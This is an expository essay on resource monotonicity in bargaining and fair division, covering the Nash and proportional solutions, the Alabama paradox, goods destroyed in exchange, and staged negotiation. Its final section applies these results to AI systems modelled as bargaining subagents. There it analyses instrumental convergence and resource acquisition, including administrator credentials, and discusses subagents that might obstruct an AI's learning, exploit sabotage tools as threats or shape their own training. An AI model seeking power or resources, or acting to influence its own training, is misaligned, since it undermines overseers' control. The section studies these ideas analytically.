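At first, the Nash rule gives Alice the lamp and Bob the desk, for a product of utilities of 10. When a bicycle is added, the rule gives Alice the lamp and the desk and Bob only the bicycle, so Bob's utility falls from 5 to 4. The product is now 20, whereas it would be only 18 if Bob had both the desk and the bicycle.

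If the desk were divisible, Alice would own a sixth of it before the bicycle arrived and just over half afterwards. Bob's utility would rise from about 4.2 to 6.2 and Alice's from 2.5 to 3.7. Adding the bicycle causes the Nash rule to move some of the desk to Alice, or all of it if the desk can't be split.

No tie-breaking rule can prevent such losses in general, according to earlier work cited by Suksompong and Teh (2023) in *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations*. The example above has no ties to break.

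The problem disappears under *binary valuations*, where each person either wants an item (value 1) or doesn't (value 0). *On Maximum Weighted Nash Welfare for Binary Valuations* (2022) proves that the Nash rule is then resource monotonic if it breaks ties suitably, even when people have unequal entitlements. An extra item adds at most one to the total number of wanted items that people hold. If the person who receives it already has plenty, they can pass one of their other items to someone else, who may pass on another. At the end of the chain, one person has one more item than before and nobody has fewer.

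The rule must break ties consistently. If Alice and Bob both want the only item, one of them has to go without. A rule that gave it to Alice, but switched to Bob when somebody added an item that neither wants, would needlessly violate monotonicity.

Suksompong and Teh extend the result to *matroid-rank valuations*. Under these, each extra item adds either 0 or 1 to a person's utility, and it never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one. A student who can take one course in each time slot has such a valuation, because a second course in the same slot adds nothing. Any rule that maximises a sum of a concave function of utilities, weighted by the parties' entitlements, is then monotonic, provided that it breaks ties in a fixed order and gives nobody an item that adds nothing. Excluding complements would not be enough on its own, since Alice's and Bob's values for the furniture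 are additive and so exclude them too. Monotonicity also depends on every item counting for 0 or 1, which means the rule never has to take away a large item to correct a small imbalance.

Seats in a parliament are identical items, and each region's entitlement is its population. Suppose three regions' populations are in the ratio 6 : 6 : 2. Hamilton's method, which the United States once used to apportion seats in Congress, gives each region its exact share rounded down and then awards the remaining seats to the regions with the largest fractions. With 10 seats, the exact shares are about 4.29, 4.29 and 1.43, so the regions get 4, 4 and 2. With 11 seats, the shares are about 4.71, 4.71 and 1.57, so the regions get 5, 5 and 1. The smallest region loses a seat because the parliament has grown. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai recall that this anomaly, known as the Alabama paradox, helped to push legislators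 towards other methods. The weighted Nash rule gives the regions 4, 4 and 2 seats when there are 10, and 5, 4 and 2 when there are 11.

### A characterisation from 2026

Under binary valuations, maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of any strictly concave function, and the same as the lexicographic egalitarian rule. Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, ask whether any other rule is as good. For two people, they prove that a rule must maximise the product if it is resource monotonic and satisfies five other axioms:

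- Nobody envies another person's share after removing some single item from it.
- Nobody can gain by misreporting which items they want.
- Relabelling the items does not change anyone's utility.
- The rule hands out every item that somebody wants, and no others.
- Nobody receives an item they do not want.

In one example, Alice wants items 1 to 4 and Bob wants items 3 to 8. The Nash rule gives them four items each. Giving Alice only items 1 and 2 and Bob the other six would also be efficient and envy-free, since Alice wants only two of Bob's items.

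The axioms about misreporting and relabelling exclude this alternative. If Alice claimed to want all eight items, the envy axiom would give her at least four, namely items 1 and 2 and at least two of the items Bob wants. The relabelling axiom requires a rule that gives her only two items in the example to give her only two whichever two of Bob's items she wants. She therefore gains by lying if the two she wants are among those she would get by claiming everything.

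This argument does not use resource monotonicity, and the axiom's role in the theorem is less clear than that of the others. Brandl and colleagues show that dropping any of the other five axioms allows rules that do not maximise the product. For resource monotonicity, they show only that dropping it allows a rule to break ties inconsistently. Their main theorem, which covers any number of people, replaces the axiom with a version of independence of lost bids, which requires the division to stay the same if someone stops wanting an item they did not receive.

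### Picking in turns

For additive utilities over indivisible items in general, people can avoid losses by taking turns to pick their favourite remaining item. When an item is added, each person picks from the old choices plus one extra. The extra is the new item at first, and anyone who takes the extra leaves behind the item they would otherwise have picked, which becomes the extra for the next person. Each pick is therefore at least as good as before, so nobody loses. This assumes that people choose honestly and break ties the same way each time.

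If Alice picks first, she takes the desk and Bob gets the lamp, giving them utilities of 3 and 1. After the bicycle is added, Alice takes the desk, Bob takes the bicycle and Alice gets the lamp. Their utilities rise to 5 and 4.

Picking in turns can be inefficient, however. Suppose Alice values four items at 5, 4, 4 and 2, and Bob values the same items at 10, 3, 2 and 1. If Alice starts, she takes the first item, Bob the second, Alice the third and Bob the last, which gives them utilities of 9 and 4. Both would prefer Bob to have the first item and Alice the other three, which would give each of them a utility of 10.

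## What can a party that would lose do, and how can the loss be prevented?

A party that would lose from an expansion has a reason to stop it. If the gift of processor time needs both signatures, Bob can block it by refusing to sign. Under the Nash solution, Alice then misses out on two extra tasks so that Bob can keep one he would have lost.

If Bob has no veto, he could disable some of the new processors. How many he has to disable before he gains depends on the solution. Under the Nash solution, only the first three of the twelve new processors hurt him, so he gains nothing until he has disabled more than nine, and he has to disable all twelve to get his fourth task back. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, he gains from the first processor he disables.

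### Holding back effort

Sometimes the set can expand only with the help of the party that would lose. In the 1975 example, suppose the larger set becomes available only if party 2 teaches party 1 a skill. Under the Nash solution, party 2 gets 0.7 if it teaches the skill and 0.75 if it doesn't. It therefore doesn't teach it, and party 1 stays at 0.75 instead of getting 1.

Samet and Kalai study players who control how far they cooperate and care only about their own utility. They prove that monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for full cooperation. The reason is easy to see in bargaining when more cooperation always enlarges the feasible set. If the solution is strongly monotonic, a party cannot lose by cooperating fully, whatever the others do. If it is not, there are two sets $S \subset T$ such that some party gets less from $T$, and that party will hold back whenever its help is needed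 to expand $S$ to $T$.

A guarantee against losing gives a party little incentive to help add resources, however. If the egalitarian solution counts Alice's and Bob's tasks equally, Bob gets 4 tasks with or without the extra processor time, so he has no reason to spend even an hour installing the processors. If his utility already accounts for that hour of work, installing them does not simply enlarge the feasible set, so monotonicity does not guarantee that he won't lose.

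### Gaining by owning less

When people own goods separately and trade them, someone may gain by destroying their own property. Aumann and Peleg gave the standard example in *A note on Gale's example* (1974). One trader owns 20 barrels of oil and the other owns 10 sacks of grain. Both have the same tastes, and they need oil and grain in fairly similar amounts. One utility function that fits is

$$u(x,y) = \left(x^{-2} + y^{-2}\right)^{-1/2},$$

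where $x$ is oil and $y$ is grain.

| Oil owned by the first trader | Price of a barrel, in sacks | First trader ends up with | Second trader ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/8 | 4 oil, 2 grain | 16 oil, 8 grain |
| 10 | 1 | 5 oil, 5 grain | 5 oil, 5 grain |

The first trader ends up with more of both goods by burning half of the oil. The price of a barrel rises eightfold, so the remaining 10 barrels are worth much more than 20 were before.

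The destruction makes the second trader worse off. Kokonas and Polemarchakis (2015), in *Short sales, destruction of resources, welfare*, point out that the market division was efficient before the destruction, so one trader could gain only if someone else lost. They compare the first trader to a monopolist who restricts supply to raise the price.

The gain can be very large. If the first trader started with 100 barrels, the market would leave it with about 1 barrel and a tenth of a sack, and burning 90 barrels would again give it 5 barrels and 5 sacks. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) measures the factor by which a trader can multiply its utility through such strategies, and notes that this factor has no upper limit, even for a trader who destroys goods instead of hiding them. It adds that lying about one's property is arguably harder than lying about one's preferences,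 because others can inspect property, at least in theory.

Choosing a different rule helps only if we give up some fairness. Thomson shows that no efficient rule can guarantee both that people never lose when their own holdings grow and that nobody would rather have made someone else's trade. This follows from Postlewaite's work on traders who hide part of what they own. Some efficient rules do prevent these losses if the only fairness requirement is that trade leaves nobody worse off.

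Kokonas and Polemarchakis also describe a case in which destruction benefits everyone. Two people each own a tree, and the trees always bear the same amount of fruit. One person has extra income in wet years and the other in dry years. They would like to insure each other, but they can trade only shares in the trees, and swapping shares in identical trees shifts no risk. If one tree bears slightly less fruit in dry years, they can insure each other by buying shares in one tree and selling shares in the other. Both can be better off even though there is less fruit.

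This could not happen under the Nash solution, where a larger feasible set never makes everyone worse off. Here the healthy tree gives more fruit but allows fewer contracts, so the larger stock does not produce a larger feasible set. The improvement also depends on short sales, in which someone sells shares they do not own. Kokonas and Polemarchakis prove that without short sales, destruction cannot make anyone better off unless it makes someone else worse off.

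### Protecting the old agreement

Bob would have no reason to obstruct the gift if he could be sure of keeping his 4 tasks. The parties can arrange this by making the old agreement their new disagreement point, so that they carry on as before if they cannot agree on how to use an expansion. Any solution that gives everyone at least their disagreement payoff then ensures that no one loses from the expansion.

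In the 1975 example, the old agreement is $(0.75, 0.75)$ and the top edge of the larger set is $y = 1 - 0.3x$. The Nash solution now maximises

$$(x - 0.75)(y - 0.75) = (x - 0.75)(0.25 - 0.3x),$$

which gives about $(0.792, 0.763)$ instead of $(1, 0.7)$. Both parties gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same result, because the part of the larger set that both prefer to the old agreement is a triangle.

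Protecting Bob from a loss is more wasteful on the server. The old agreement of 4 tasks each already uses all the memory, so Alice cannot run more tasks unless Bob runs fewer. The agreement therefore stays at $(4,4)$ and the new processor time goes unused, just as if Bob had vetoed the gift.

If the parties divide actual goods, they can protect everyone by leaving existing holdings alone and dividing only the new goods. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that market division from equal shares leaves nobody worse off than before the items arrived, if some division benefits everyone who could benefit and harms nobody. To apply this to later additions, we have to assume that people value the new goods independently of what they already own.

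Dividing each addition separately can miss gains from trade. Suppose party 1 values a unit of good A at 2 and a unit of good B at 1, and party 2 has the opposite values. If two units of A arrive first, each party gets one. When a unit of B arrives, each gets half of it. Both would gain if party 1 traded its half unit of B for half a unit of A, so the parties should trade after each division.

Protection also makes the outcome depend on the order of events. Suppose Alice and Bob will eventually have a server with 24 units of memory and 24 of processor time, but one good arrives in full before the other. They use the Nash solution each time, and the first agreement becomes the disagreement point for the second:

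| First server | First agreement | Agreement with 24 units of each |
|---|---|---|
| 12 memory, 24 processor time | $(6, 3)$ | $(8.25, 7.5)$ |
| 24 memory, 12 processor time | $(3, 6)$ | $(7.5, 8.25)$ |
| 24 of each from the start | none | $(8, 8)$ |

In the first row, Alice's early lead strengthens her position in the second negotiation, so she wants the processor time to arrive first. Bob wants the memory first. Neither has a reason to block an expansion, but each has a reason to delay the one the other party wants first.

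### Negotiating in stages

Kalai's axiom of *step-by-step negotiation* excludes this dependence on order. In words, if the parties first settle a smaller problem and then use its solution as the disagreement point for a larger one, they must reach the same agreement as if they had started with the larger one:

$$F(T, d) = F\big(T,\, F(S,d)\big) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T.$$

The axiom is demanding because it must hold for every smaller set $S$. If the solution never gives a party less than its disagreement payoff, the right-hand side gives each party at least what it gets from $S$. No party then loses when $S$ grows into $T$, so the solution is strongly monotonic. Only the proportional solutions satisfy both this axiom and Kalai's other axioms.

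Proportional solutions satisfy the axiom because they move in a fixed direction. Stopping at the edge of $S$ and then continuing that way leads to the same point of $T$ as going there directly. In the 1975 example, the egalitarian solution of the larger set is about $(0.769, 0.769)$, with or without a stop at $(0.75, 0.75)$.

A related axiom concerns parties who are waiting to learn whether an expansion will happen. Talks may collapse while they wait, so they might want an interim agreement that gives each of them more if that happens. They will find it hard to sign one if it also affects the final agreement. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, requires that the parties can always find an interim agreement that is better for everyone than the original disagreement point and leaves the final agreement the same, whether or not the expansion happens.

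The Nash solution fails this test. Suppose the feasible set is a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the corner at $(1,0)$ may move to $(2,0)$. The Nash solution is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ if the corner stays and $(1, \tfrac12)$ if it moves. An interim agreement leaves the first outcome unchanged only if it gives both parties the same amount, and the second only if it gives party 1 twice as much as party 2. No interim agreement can do both, so each party has a reason to fight over its terms.

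Rachmilevitch proves that only the proportional solutions pass, given translation invariance, continuity and the condition that nobody gets less than their disagreement payoff.

O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004), in *Bargaining with an agenda*, accept that the outcome depends on order and study bargaining when the feasible set grows smoothly. Their examples are labour contracts signed every year, and peace talks that deal with territory, economic questions and other issues one at a time. An *agenda* is the sequence of growing feasible sets. The agreement reached at each moment becomes the disagreement point for the next.

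Over a very short time, the new options that both parties prefer to their current agreement form almost a triangle. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions agree on triangles, so it makes no difference which one the parties use. If the frontier is $y = g(x,t)$, the path of agreements satisfies

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = |g_x|.$$

If party 2 would currently have to give up three units of utility for each unit party 1 gains, party 2's next gain is three times as large as party 1's. Both always gain because the frontier slopes downwards and keeps moving outwards.

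When the parties are dividing money, this rule splits every new dollar equally, whatever their utility functions are. If an extra dollar is currently worth three times as much utility to party 2 as to party 1, the slope is 3, so party 2 must gain three times as much utility as party 1. That happens when both get the same amount of money. In the earlier example, where Alice's utility is $x$ and Bob's is $\sqrt{x}$, Alice gets two thirds under the Nash solution for the whole stock, but half if the money arrives gradually and the parties settle each bit as it comes.

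O'Neill and colleagues prove that, in general, the path stays the same if we replace anyone's utility function with another that ranks the outcomes in the same way, even though their axioms require this only for changes of unit and zero. Shapley showed in 1969 that no efficient and symmetric solution has this property when two parties face a single feasible set. The agenda adds information that a single feasible set lacks, because the slope of the current frontier serves as an exchange rate between the parties' utilities.

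Their counterpart of Kalai's axiom is much weaker. It requires parties who restart from one of their interim agreements to continue along the same path, but only for the agenda they are already following. A different agenda can lead to a different agreement on the same final set. O'Neill and colleagues take the agenda as given and mention other work that treats choosing it as a separate bargaining game.

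### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

Bob might accept a risk of losing a task in return for a chance to gain two. Suppose Alice and Bob know that their original server will soon get 12 more units of either processor time or memory, and that the two are equally likely. They can choose a policy now:

| Policy | If processor time arrives | If memory arrives | Expected tasks for each |
|---|---|---|---|
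| Protect the old agreement | $(4, 4)$ | $(4, 4)$ | 4 |
| Use the Nash solution afterwards | $(6, 3)$ | $(3, 6)$ | 4.5 |
| Run as many tasks as possible | $(12, 0)$ | $(0, 12)$ | 6 |

If Bob cares only about his expected number of tasks, he prefers the second policy to the first, although it may leave him with 3. He should like the third policy even more, although it may leave him with none. If the parties apply the Nash solution to the policies themselves, with expected tasks as the utilities, each gets 6 tasks in expectation. So the Nash solution's recommendation depends on whether the parties apply it before or after they know what will arrive.

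Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asks which solutions avoid conflicts over timing. If the feasible set will be $S$ or $T$ with equal probability, the parties' possible expected utilities form the average of the two sets, $\tfrac12 S + \tfrac12 T$. One of his conditions, linearity, makes the timing irrelevant:

$$F\big(\tfrac12 S + \tfrac12 T\big) = \tfrac12 F(S) + \tfrac12 F(T).$$

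A linear and efficient solution must maximise a sum of utilities, possibly with weights. Concavity weakens linearity by replacing its equals sign with $\ge$ for each party, so nobody loses by agreeing early. Myerson proves that any concave and efficient solution that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

The Nash solution is neither, so agreeing early must sometimes hurt someone under it. For example, the feasible set might be equally likely to be the rectangle with opposite corners at $(0,0)$ and $(0.1, 1)$ or the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the parties wait, they get $(0.1, 1)$ or $(0.5, 0.5)$, so their expected utilities are $(0.3, 0.75)$. If they agree early, the Nash solution gives each an expected utility of 0.525. Party 2 would rather wait, because both parties can get their maximum utility if the set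 turns out to be the rectangle.

On the server, an early agreement also requires enough uncertainty. If processor time arrives with probability $p$, using the Nash solution afterwards gives Bob an expected $3p + 6(1-p)$ tasks, which is more than 4 only if $p$ is below two thirds. Alice expects more than 4 only if $p$ is above one third.

Once Bob knows that processor time is coming, he expects 3 tasks instead of 4 and wants to withdraw, so his earlier consent protects Alice only if it is binding. If nobody asked him in time, she can argue that he would have agreed, but he can reply that he never had the chance at 6 tasks that would have made the risk worthwhile. I find his reply convincing for a single gift, but less so if gifts of both kinds arrive regularly and he has kept the tasks he gained from earlier ones.

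Rachmilevitch points out that a contract made in advance, with separate terms for each possible feasible set, takes effect only after the parties learn which set they face. It does not help them if talks collapse before then, and it may be complicated and expensive to write.

### Paying the loser

If Alice can pay Bob, she can compensate him after the direction is known. Suppose each task is worth \$1 to whoever runs it. The gift then raises the total from \$8 to \$12 if Alice runs all the tasks, and she can pay Bob anything between \$4 and \$8 without leaving either of them worse off than before the gift.

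If both parties value money equally and can pay each other as much as necessary, the feasible set is a triangle with equal sides along the two axes, whatever goods they own. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions then all split the total equally, provided both parties get nothing if they disagree. Alice and Bob each get \$4 before the gift and \$6 afterwards. Increasing the stock of goods cannot lower the total, so neither party loses.

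Even with payments, Bob still loses \$1 under the rule based on the Shapley value. He avoids a loss only if the payments start from what he had before, or if they divide the joint total without regard to what each person could achieve alone.

Alice must also gain enough to cover Bob's loss. If a task is worth \$1 to her and \$3 to him, her two extra tasks are worth less than the one he loses, so she would not be willing to pay him enough, and the memory would be better left with Bob. She also needs cash, and if she gets the memory before she pays, Bob needs a way to enforce her promise.

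The hardest requirement is knowing how much Bob loses, since he benefits from exaggerating. *Fair Allocation of Improvements* (2025) studies people who hold old apartments and receive new ones, with payments that depend on the values they report. Someone who lies changes both what they pay and which apartment they get, and the paper shows that they may end up worse off. That risk may discourage lying, but it doesn't guarantee honesty.

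### When the fallback moves too

So far, expansions have left the disagreement payoffs unchanged unless the parties chose to change them. But new resources can also raise what a party would get without an agreement. Two business partners divide a profit of 1, and neither gets anything if they separate. They value money equally, so each gets 0.5. The profit then grows to 1.2 because of new customers, most of whom would follow partner 1 if the partnership ended. Partner 1 could now make 0.6 alone, while partner 2 would still make nothing.

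Working together is worth 0.6 more than separating, and the partners split this difference equally. The agreement is $(0.9, 0.3)$, so partner 2 loses 0.2 even though the profit has grown by a fifth. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give this result. Strong monotonicity does not prevent this loss, because the disagreement point has moved.

If the profit is $M$ and the partners' fallbacks are $d_1$ and $d_2$, partner 2 gets

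$$\tfrac12\,(M + d_2 - d_1).$$

Partner 2 therefore loses whenever partner 1's fallback rises relative to partner 2's by more than the profit rises. In the example, the fallback rises by 0.6 and the profit by only 0.2, so partner 2 would have been better off turning the new customers away.

Protecting the old agreement still works here. If partner 2 is guaranteed 0.5 and partner 1 is guaranteed 0.6, there is 0.1 left to split, and the agreement is $(0.65, 0.55)$. But if partner 1 could make 0.8 alone, only 0.4 would remain for partner 2, and partner 1 would leave rather than honour the guarantee. Partner 2 is then safe only if partner 1 gave up the right to take the customers before those customers arrived, for example in the original partnership contract. Without such a clause, partner 1 gains half a unit for every unit it adds to its fallback, even if the joint profit does not grow.

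## Does every subagent of a composite AI gain when the AI acquires resources?

Several researchers model a single agent as a bargain among parts that have their own goals. The parts are *subagents* and the whole is a *composite agent*. Unlike business partners, subagents usually cannot separate. If an AI system works like this, the monotonicity theorems are relevant to a simple argument that all of its subagents should favour acquiring more resources, because resources help with almost any goal.

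### One agent as a bargain

Baqaee's *Intertemporal Choice* is a precedent from economics that uses bargaining axioms to describe how a person weighs one period against another. Four axioms imply that the person maximises a weighted geometric average of each period's utility, where the standard model uses a weighted arithmetic average.

Scott Garrabrant's *geometric rationality* uses the same kind of average more widely. In *The Geometric Expectation*, he interprets Nash bargaining as what you would choose if you did not know which of the parties you were and maximised the geometric average of their expected utilities. If $w_i$ is the probability of being subagent $i$, the composite maximises

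$$\prod_i u_i^{\,w_i}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

With equal weights, this is the Nash solution when every party gets zero if they disagree, an assumption that *unpacking geometric rationality* notes.

A composite of this kind can prefer a lottery to both of its prizes. Suppose one action gives two subagents utilities of $(1,0)$ and another gives them $(0,1)$. The product of their utilities is zero under either action, but a coin toss between the actions gives each subagent an expected utility of $\tfrac12$, so the product of their expected utilities is $\tfrac14$. An agent that maximises the expected value of a single utility function never has such a preference.

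Richard Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* (2024) is less formal. It assumes that an agent's goals act like subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. They bargain with each other and with a higher-level goal of making the agent's goals more systematic. Outside incentives affect their bargaining positions but do not dominate. Ngo comes close to the question of expansion when he says that becoming smarter opens up many more bargains that benefit everyone, and that he can easily honour the wishes of his younger selves because he now has more resources. But he does not say how subagents would divide the gains, and he calls the whole frame speculative.

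The most mathematical proposal comes from Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each subagent by a probability distribution $P_i$ over a fixed list of outcomes, such as the next word a language model might produce. The subagent's utility from an outcome $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$, so it values the outcomes to which it gives high probability. The composite's distribution is

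$$P(o) \propto \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i},$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ sum to 1. This multiplies probabilities but adds utilities, because the utilities are logarithms. Despite the product, it is closer to the utilitarian solution than to Nash's.

Lee and colleagues ask when every subagent gets a higher expected utility from the composite's distribution than from its own. This is impossible with two outcomes and two subagents that disagree. The composite's probability of the first outcome lies between theirs. The subagent with the lower probability gains from the composite's higher one only if its own is more than half, and the other gains from the composite's lower one only if its own is less than half. These conditions cannot both hold, because the lower probability would then exceed the higher one.

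Both subagents can gain when there are three outcomes. Suppose one subagent has probabilities of 8%, 2% and 90%, the other has 2%, 8% and 90%, and they have equal weights. The composite gives the outcomes probabilities of about 4%, 4% and 92%. Each subagent's expected utility rises from about $-0.375$ to $-0.360$, because the composite produces the outcome they both favour more often than either would alone.

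These results compare a subagent alone with the same subagent in a group. The list of outcomes never changes, so the results don't show how a group's subagents fare before and after it acquires something. Adding an outcome to the list would cause another problem, because probabilities must sum to 1. Giving the new outcome some probability lowers the utility of the old ones, even for a subagent that likes them as much as before.

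### The argument and its two steps

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that resources and power are useful for a wide range of goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in this idea but little reason to think it predicts very much. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* extends the idea to groups. As a group becomes larger and more diverse, fewer subgoals are useful to all its members, leaving only the most general ones. The essay therefore predicts that diverse groups will cooperate in pursuing things like resources. This prediction assumes that the members' goals do not conflict, and the essay describes cases where they do as much more complicated.

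Applied to subagents, the argument has two steps:

1. New resources enlarge the set of utilities that the subagents can jointly reach.
2. Each subagent therefore ends up at least as well off as before.

The first step is sound if the resources are free and the AI can leave them unused. The second is an instance of resource monotonicity, so whether it holds depends on how the composite combines its subagents' interests. None of these proposals includes a proof of it. The conclusions drawn here from the bargaining theorems extend them to subagents and are not experimental findings about AI systems.

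Suppose an AI runs the original server, which has 12 units of memory and 12 of processor time. One subagent has Alice's tasks and the other has Bob's, and each one's utility is the number of its tasks that the AI runs. Neither subagent cares whether the other's tasks run, so they compete only because they need the same memory.

Doubling the processor time may not be a fair test, because Bob could not use the extra time even if he had the whole server. Suppose instead that the AI acquires 12 units of processor time and 1 unit of memory. Alone, Alice could now run 12 tasks instead of 6, and Bob 6.5 instead of 6, so the new resources serve both goals, as instrumental convergence suggests. But the product of their task counts is now largest when Alice runs 6.5 tasks and Bob runs 3.25, down from 4. A subagent can therefore receive less even when the AI's total resources would let it do more on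 its own.

*The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* suggests that groups may prefer resources that all members can use at once, such as administrator credentials, to resources that they have to split, such as money. But even a resource that everyone can use may leave one subagent worse off. Suppose the AI discovers an algorithm that halves the processor time needed for every task. Each subagent can use it without depriving the other, but it has the same effect as doubling the processor time, so Bob again loses a task under the product rule.

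### Which acquisitions make everyone better off?

The answer depends on the resource and on how the composite weighs its subagents:

| What the AI acquires | Largest product | Largest sum | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of one divisible resource | Nobody loses | Nobody loses | Nobody loses |
| More of several resources with additive utilities | Nobody loses | Nobody loses | Nobody loses |
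| More of a complement (processor time doubles) | $(4,4) \to (6,3)$ | $(4,4) \to (12,0)$ | $(4,4) \to (4,4)$ |
| More hours, and a better fallback for one subagent | $(50,50) \to (75,35)$ | $(50,50) \to (55,55)$ | $(50,50) \to (75,35)$ |

The top two rows assume that resources are divisible, that each extra unit is worth no more to a subagent than the one before, that fallbacks stay at zero, and that the composite keeps the same units and breaks ties consistently. Without these assumptions, "nobody loses" can fail, as it did for the indivisible desk and bicycle.

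Unequal weights do not solve the problem of complements. If Bob's weight in the product is at least two thirds, doubling the processor time doesn't hurt him. But if the memory doubles instead, Alice needs a weight of at least two thirds to avoid losing. They cannot both have that much, so at least one of the two acquisitions would hurt one of them.

Complementarity between resources does not make any subagent lose in two important cases. First, if memory and processor time double together, the AI can run twice as many of every combination of tasks, and all three rules give each subagent 8 tasks. Second, if the AI can buy and sell both resources at fixed prices, it can exchange surplus processor time for memory. Only its total wealth then matters, and wealth is a single divisible resource, so the top row of the table applies. I think this is the best case for the unanimity argument, which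 is fairly convincing for money but weaker for things that an AI may be unable to buy, such as its overseers' trust or more time before a deadline.

### When a resource changes the fallback

In the bottom row of the table, the AI divides 100 hours of computing time between two subagents that value every hour equally. If they disagree, neither gets anything. The AI then acquires 10 more hours, along with a tool that would let the first subagent secure 40 hours if bargaining broke down. As with the business partners, the product and equal-gain rules give the first subagent its 40 hours plus half of the remaining 70, which leaves 35 for the second, down from 50. The sum is the same however they divide the hours, so the table breaks ties in favor of the most equal division.

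*Coalitional agency* gives an example of a fallback that could matter in practice. A subagent that shares human goals might gain influence because it could easily warn people about the other subagents, even if it never does. If so, giving the AI a new channel for talking to people could make the other subagents worse off, even if they found the channel very useful.

Some capabilities are useful only as threats. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses a solution for parties who can pay each other, in which each party's payoff depends partly on how much harm it could do. If one party gains an option that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay \$1,000 to avoid, the first can demand \$500 for not using it. In a composite AI whose subagents bargain this way, a tool that let one subagent sabotage another would transfer utility from the second to the first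 without producing anything.

Diffractor tentatively proposes restricting the parties' fallback strategies to ones that are best responses to each other. No party could then improve its position with a threat it would not want to carry out. But many combinations of strategies usually meet this condition, and Diffractor leaves open how to choose among them.

### What the composite would do

The AI may still acquire the processor time even if Bob loses. The acquisition raises the product of the task counts from 16 to 18, so a composite that maximises this product does better by its own standard. More generally, if a composite maximises any fixed function of its subagents' utilities, a free acquisition never lowers the highest value it can reach, because the old division remains available. When monotonicity fails, the subagents no longer all favour the acquisition, but the composite still has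 an incentive to make it.

We can measure the strength of this incentive by asking how much memory the AI would give up in return for doubling its processor time:

| What the composite maximises | Value before and after | Tasks afterwards | Most memory it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $16 \to 18$ | $(6,3)$ | 0.69 units |
| Sum | $8 \to 12$ | $(12,0)$ | 4 units |
| Smallest gain | $4 \to 4$ | $(4,4)$ | None |

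With $m$ units of memory and plenty of processor time, the largest product is $m^2/8$, which exceeds 16 only if $m$ is above about 11.31. The largest sum is $m$ tasks, all Alice's, which exceeds 8 whenever $m$ is above 8. The smallest gain is at most $m/3$, so giving up any memory lowers it.

Of the three composites, only the one that raises the smallest gain has subagents with no reason to object, and it is also the only one with no reason to acquire the processor time. So agreement among subagents is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to seek resources, and the rule that combines their interests matters more. The composite that adds utilities would give up the most memory of the three and also treats Bob worst.

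The claim about the whole's incentive depends on the fallbacks staying fixed. Suppose the tool in the computing-hours example would secure 60 hours for the first subagent instead of 40. The division would then be $(85, 25)$, and the product of the gains, measured from the original fallbacks, would drop from 2,500 to 2,125. A composite that foresaw this would decline both the tool and the extra hours, unless it could commit in advance to ignoring the new fallback.

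### Subagents with vetoes

A composite may also hold back if its subagents can block changes. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) models an agent as a committee that makes a change only if no member's utility falls. Suppose one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. The committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse, but it will swap either one for a pizza with both toppings. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of possibilities, as long as the preferences contain no cycles.

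He does not discuss acquiring resources, but we can apply the model to the server. If a committee starts at $(4,4)$, Bob would veto an acquisition that moves it to $(6,3)$. The committee could still accept the processor time on the condition that Bob keeps his 4 tasks, which is the protection of old agreements discussed earlier. If it started at $(6,3)$ instead, Alice would veto a return to $(4,4)$. So two AIs with the same subagents and resources could behave differently because of their histories.

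Neither product formula gives subagents a veto of this kind. Lee and colleagues describe a *veto effect*: if any subagent with a positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, so does the composite. Similarly, a composite that maximises the product of utilities will not leave a subagent with zero utility if it can give everyone something. But this protects subagents only from the worst possible result, so Bob can still lose a task.

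Even without a veto, a subagent might obstruct an acquisition that requires its help, just as a negotiator who expects to lose may hold back effort. Ngo suggests that AIs may come to influence their own training, for example through which data they produce or how they explore. If a single subagent could do the same, one that expected to lose might keep the AI from learning how to acquire the resource. This extends Ngo's suggestion from AIs to their subagents, and it assumes that the subagent can foresee how the gains would be divided.

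Lee and colleagues prove that when a subagent gains from joining a group, its own parts may still lose. So if Alice's side consisted of several smaller subagents, they might not all gain from her extra tasks, and any that lost might use a veto if it had one.

### Do trained models have subagents?

Everything so far assumes that the subagents exist. A simple chess program that searches for the move with the highest score can pursue a goal without any parts that bargain. Ngo acknowledges that crediting subagents with an understanding of their situation is speculative. He finds this plausible for subagents that correspond to broad worldviews, and less so for lower-level ones.

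We also can't easily tell which subagents a given model has. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution in their framework can be split into any number of distinct subagents. For example, a model that chooses between two words with equal probability could consist of one subagent that gives them 80% and 20% and another that gives them 20% and 80%. It would produce the same output if the subagents gave them 60% and 40%, and 40% and 60%. Unless we know which decomposition is right, we can't tell which subagents, if any, would lose when the model acquires resources. To find out, researchers would need evidence from inside the model or from how its behaviour changes across situations.

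*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent if treating its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. One of its examples is the actor-critic design, which is common in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions for which the critic predicts a high reward, and the critic tries to make its predictions accurate. Together they behave like an agent that aims at the actual reward, although neither component does.

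This example supports distinguishing the incentives of the parts from those of the whole. If more computing power led to more reward, the pair might behave as though it wanted computing power, even if neither component had a goal that we could describe as favouring it. Asking whether the components would agree to the acquisition would then be the wrong way to predict the system's behaviour.

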